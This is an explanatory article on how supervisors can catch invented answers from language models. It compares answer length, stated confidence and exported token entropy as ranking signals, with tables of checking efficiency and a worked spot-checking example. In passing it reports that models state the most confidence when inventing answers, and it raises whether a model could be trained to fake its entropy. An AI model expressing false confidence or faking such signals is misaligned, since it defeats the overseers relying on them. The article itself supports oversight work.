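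In practice, text does carry some information. When Mason and Anand ranked answers by length, the AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the ranking puts a randomly chosen problem case above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by the models' stated confidence gave an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models stated the most confidence when they were inventing answers. Reversing that ranking would give 0.64 to 0.72, so stated confidence could still help a supervisor who knew it was misleading.

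### Exporting the model's uncertainty

Mason and Anand propose that developers also release the model's uncertainty about each token. If the model gives token v a probability p(v), the entropy is

H = −(sum of p(v) · log p(v) over all tokens v)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and higher when it spreads probability over many tokens. Exporting it adds about 2.4% to the cost of running the model. Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to manipulate than wording because the model computes it while generating the text, but they leave open whether a developer could train a model to fake its entropy.

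The test used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Entropy reached a pooled AUC of 0.757, while no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The table shows the share of correct responses when a supervisor checks some of them and replaces invented answers with "I don't know". Without any checking, that share is 75.8%. The column for random choice is calculated from that figure, assuming that every check of a wrong response corrects it.

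| Share checked | Random choice | Ranked by length | Ranked by entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Choosing which responses to check by entropy beats choosing by length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, and the gain looks larger as a count of errors. Checking 10% of the responses means checking 80. About 19 of those would be wrong if chosen at random, 27 if chosen by length and 47 if chosen by entropy.

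The signal fails on citations, where the models had lower entropy for invented references than for real ones, so the last column adds a search to check whether the cited source exists. An honest "I don't know" can also have entropy as low as a confident fact. Elsewhere, the paper inconsistently describes invented answers as having both lower and higher entropy, so a developer would have to test which holds on their own data. The accuracy figures also won't carry over directly to real use, where far fewer questions are unanswerable than in this test.

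### Forty claims in twenty minutes

Suppose a report contains 40 claims, 4 of them false. Each claim takes 2 minutes to check, and the reader recognises every false claim they check. Checking all 40 would take 80 minutes, but the reader has 20, enough for 10 claims.

If 4 of 40 claims are false and the reader checks 10 at random, they catch 1 false claim on average and have about a 30% chance of catching none. If they instead check the first ten claims in a ranking that puts three of the false ones there, they catch 3 in the same time. Among the 30 unchecked claims, an average of 3 are false after random checking (10%), compared with 1 after using the ranking (3.3%).

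That ranking is better than Mason and Anand's. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, their AUC of 0.757 puts about 2.3 of the four in the first ten. The table also includes two other ways to use the reader's time.

| Method | Claims the reader checks | Minutes | False claims caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Ranking with an AUC of 0.757 | 10 | 20 | 2.3 |
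| Ranking with three in the first ten | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Checking what a 90% accurate program flags | 7.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Evidence beside each claim, 30 seconds per check | 40 | 20 | 4 |

The last row depends on the assumed 30 seconds, but it shows why the time each check takes matters so much, since a reader who can check every claim doesn't need a ranking. The fourth row depends just as heavily on the 90%. A program that flagged only 29.3% of false claims, as Madiraju's largest judge did with invented facts, would point the reader to 1.2 of the four false claims.

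Readers already decide informally which claims to check first. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* checks answers that "seem strange". This catches obvious mistakes but can miss invented claims, which often read as smoothly as true ones. A better rule also considers the harm an error would do. A drug dose with a 5% chance of being wrong may deserve checking before a birth year with a 50% chance.
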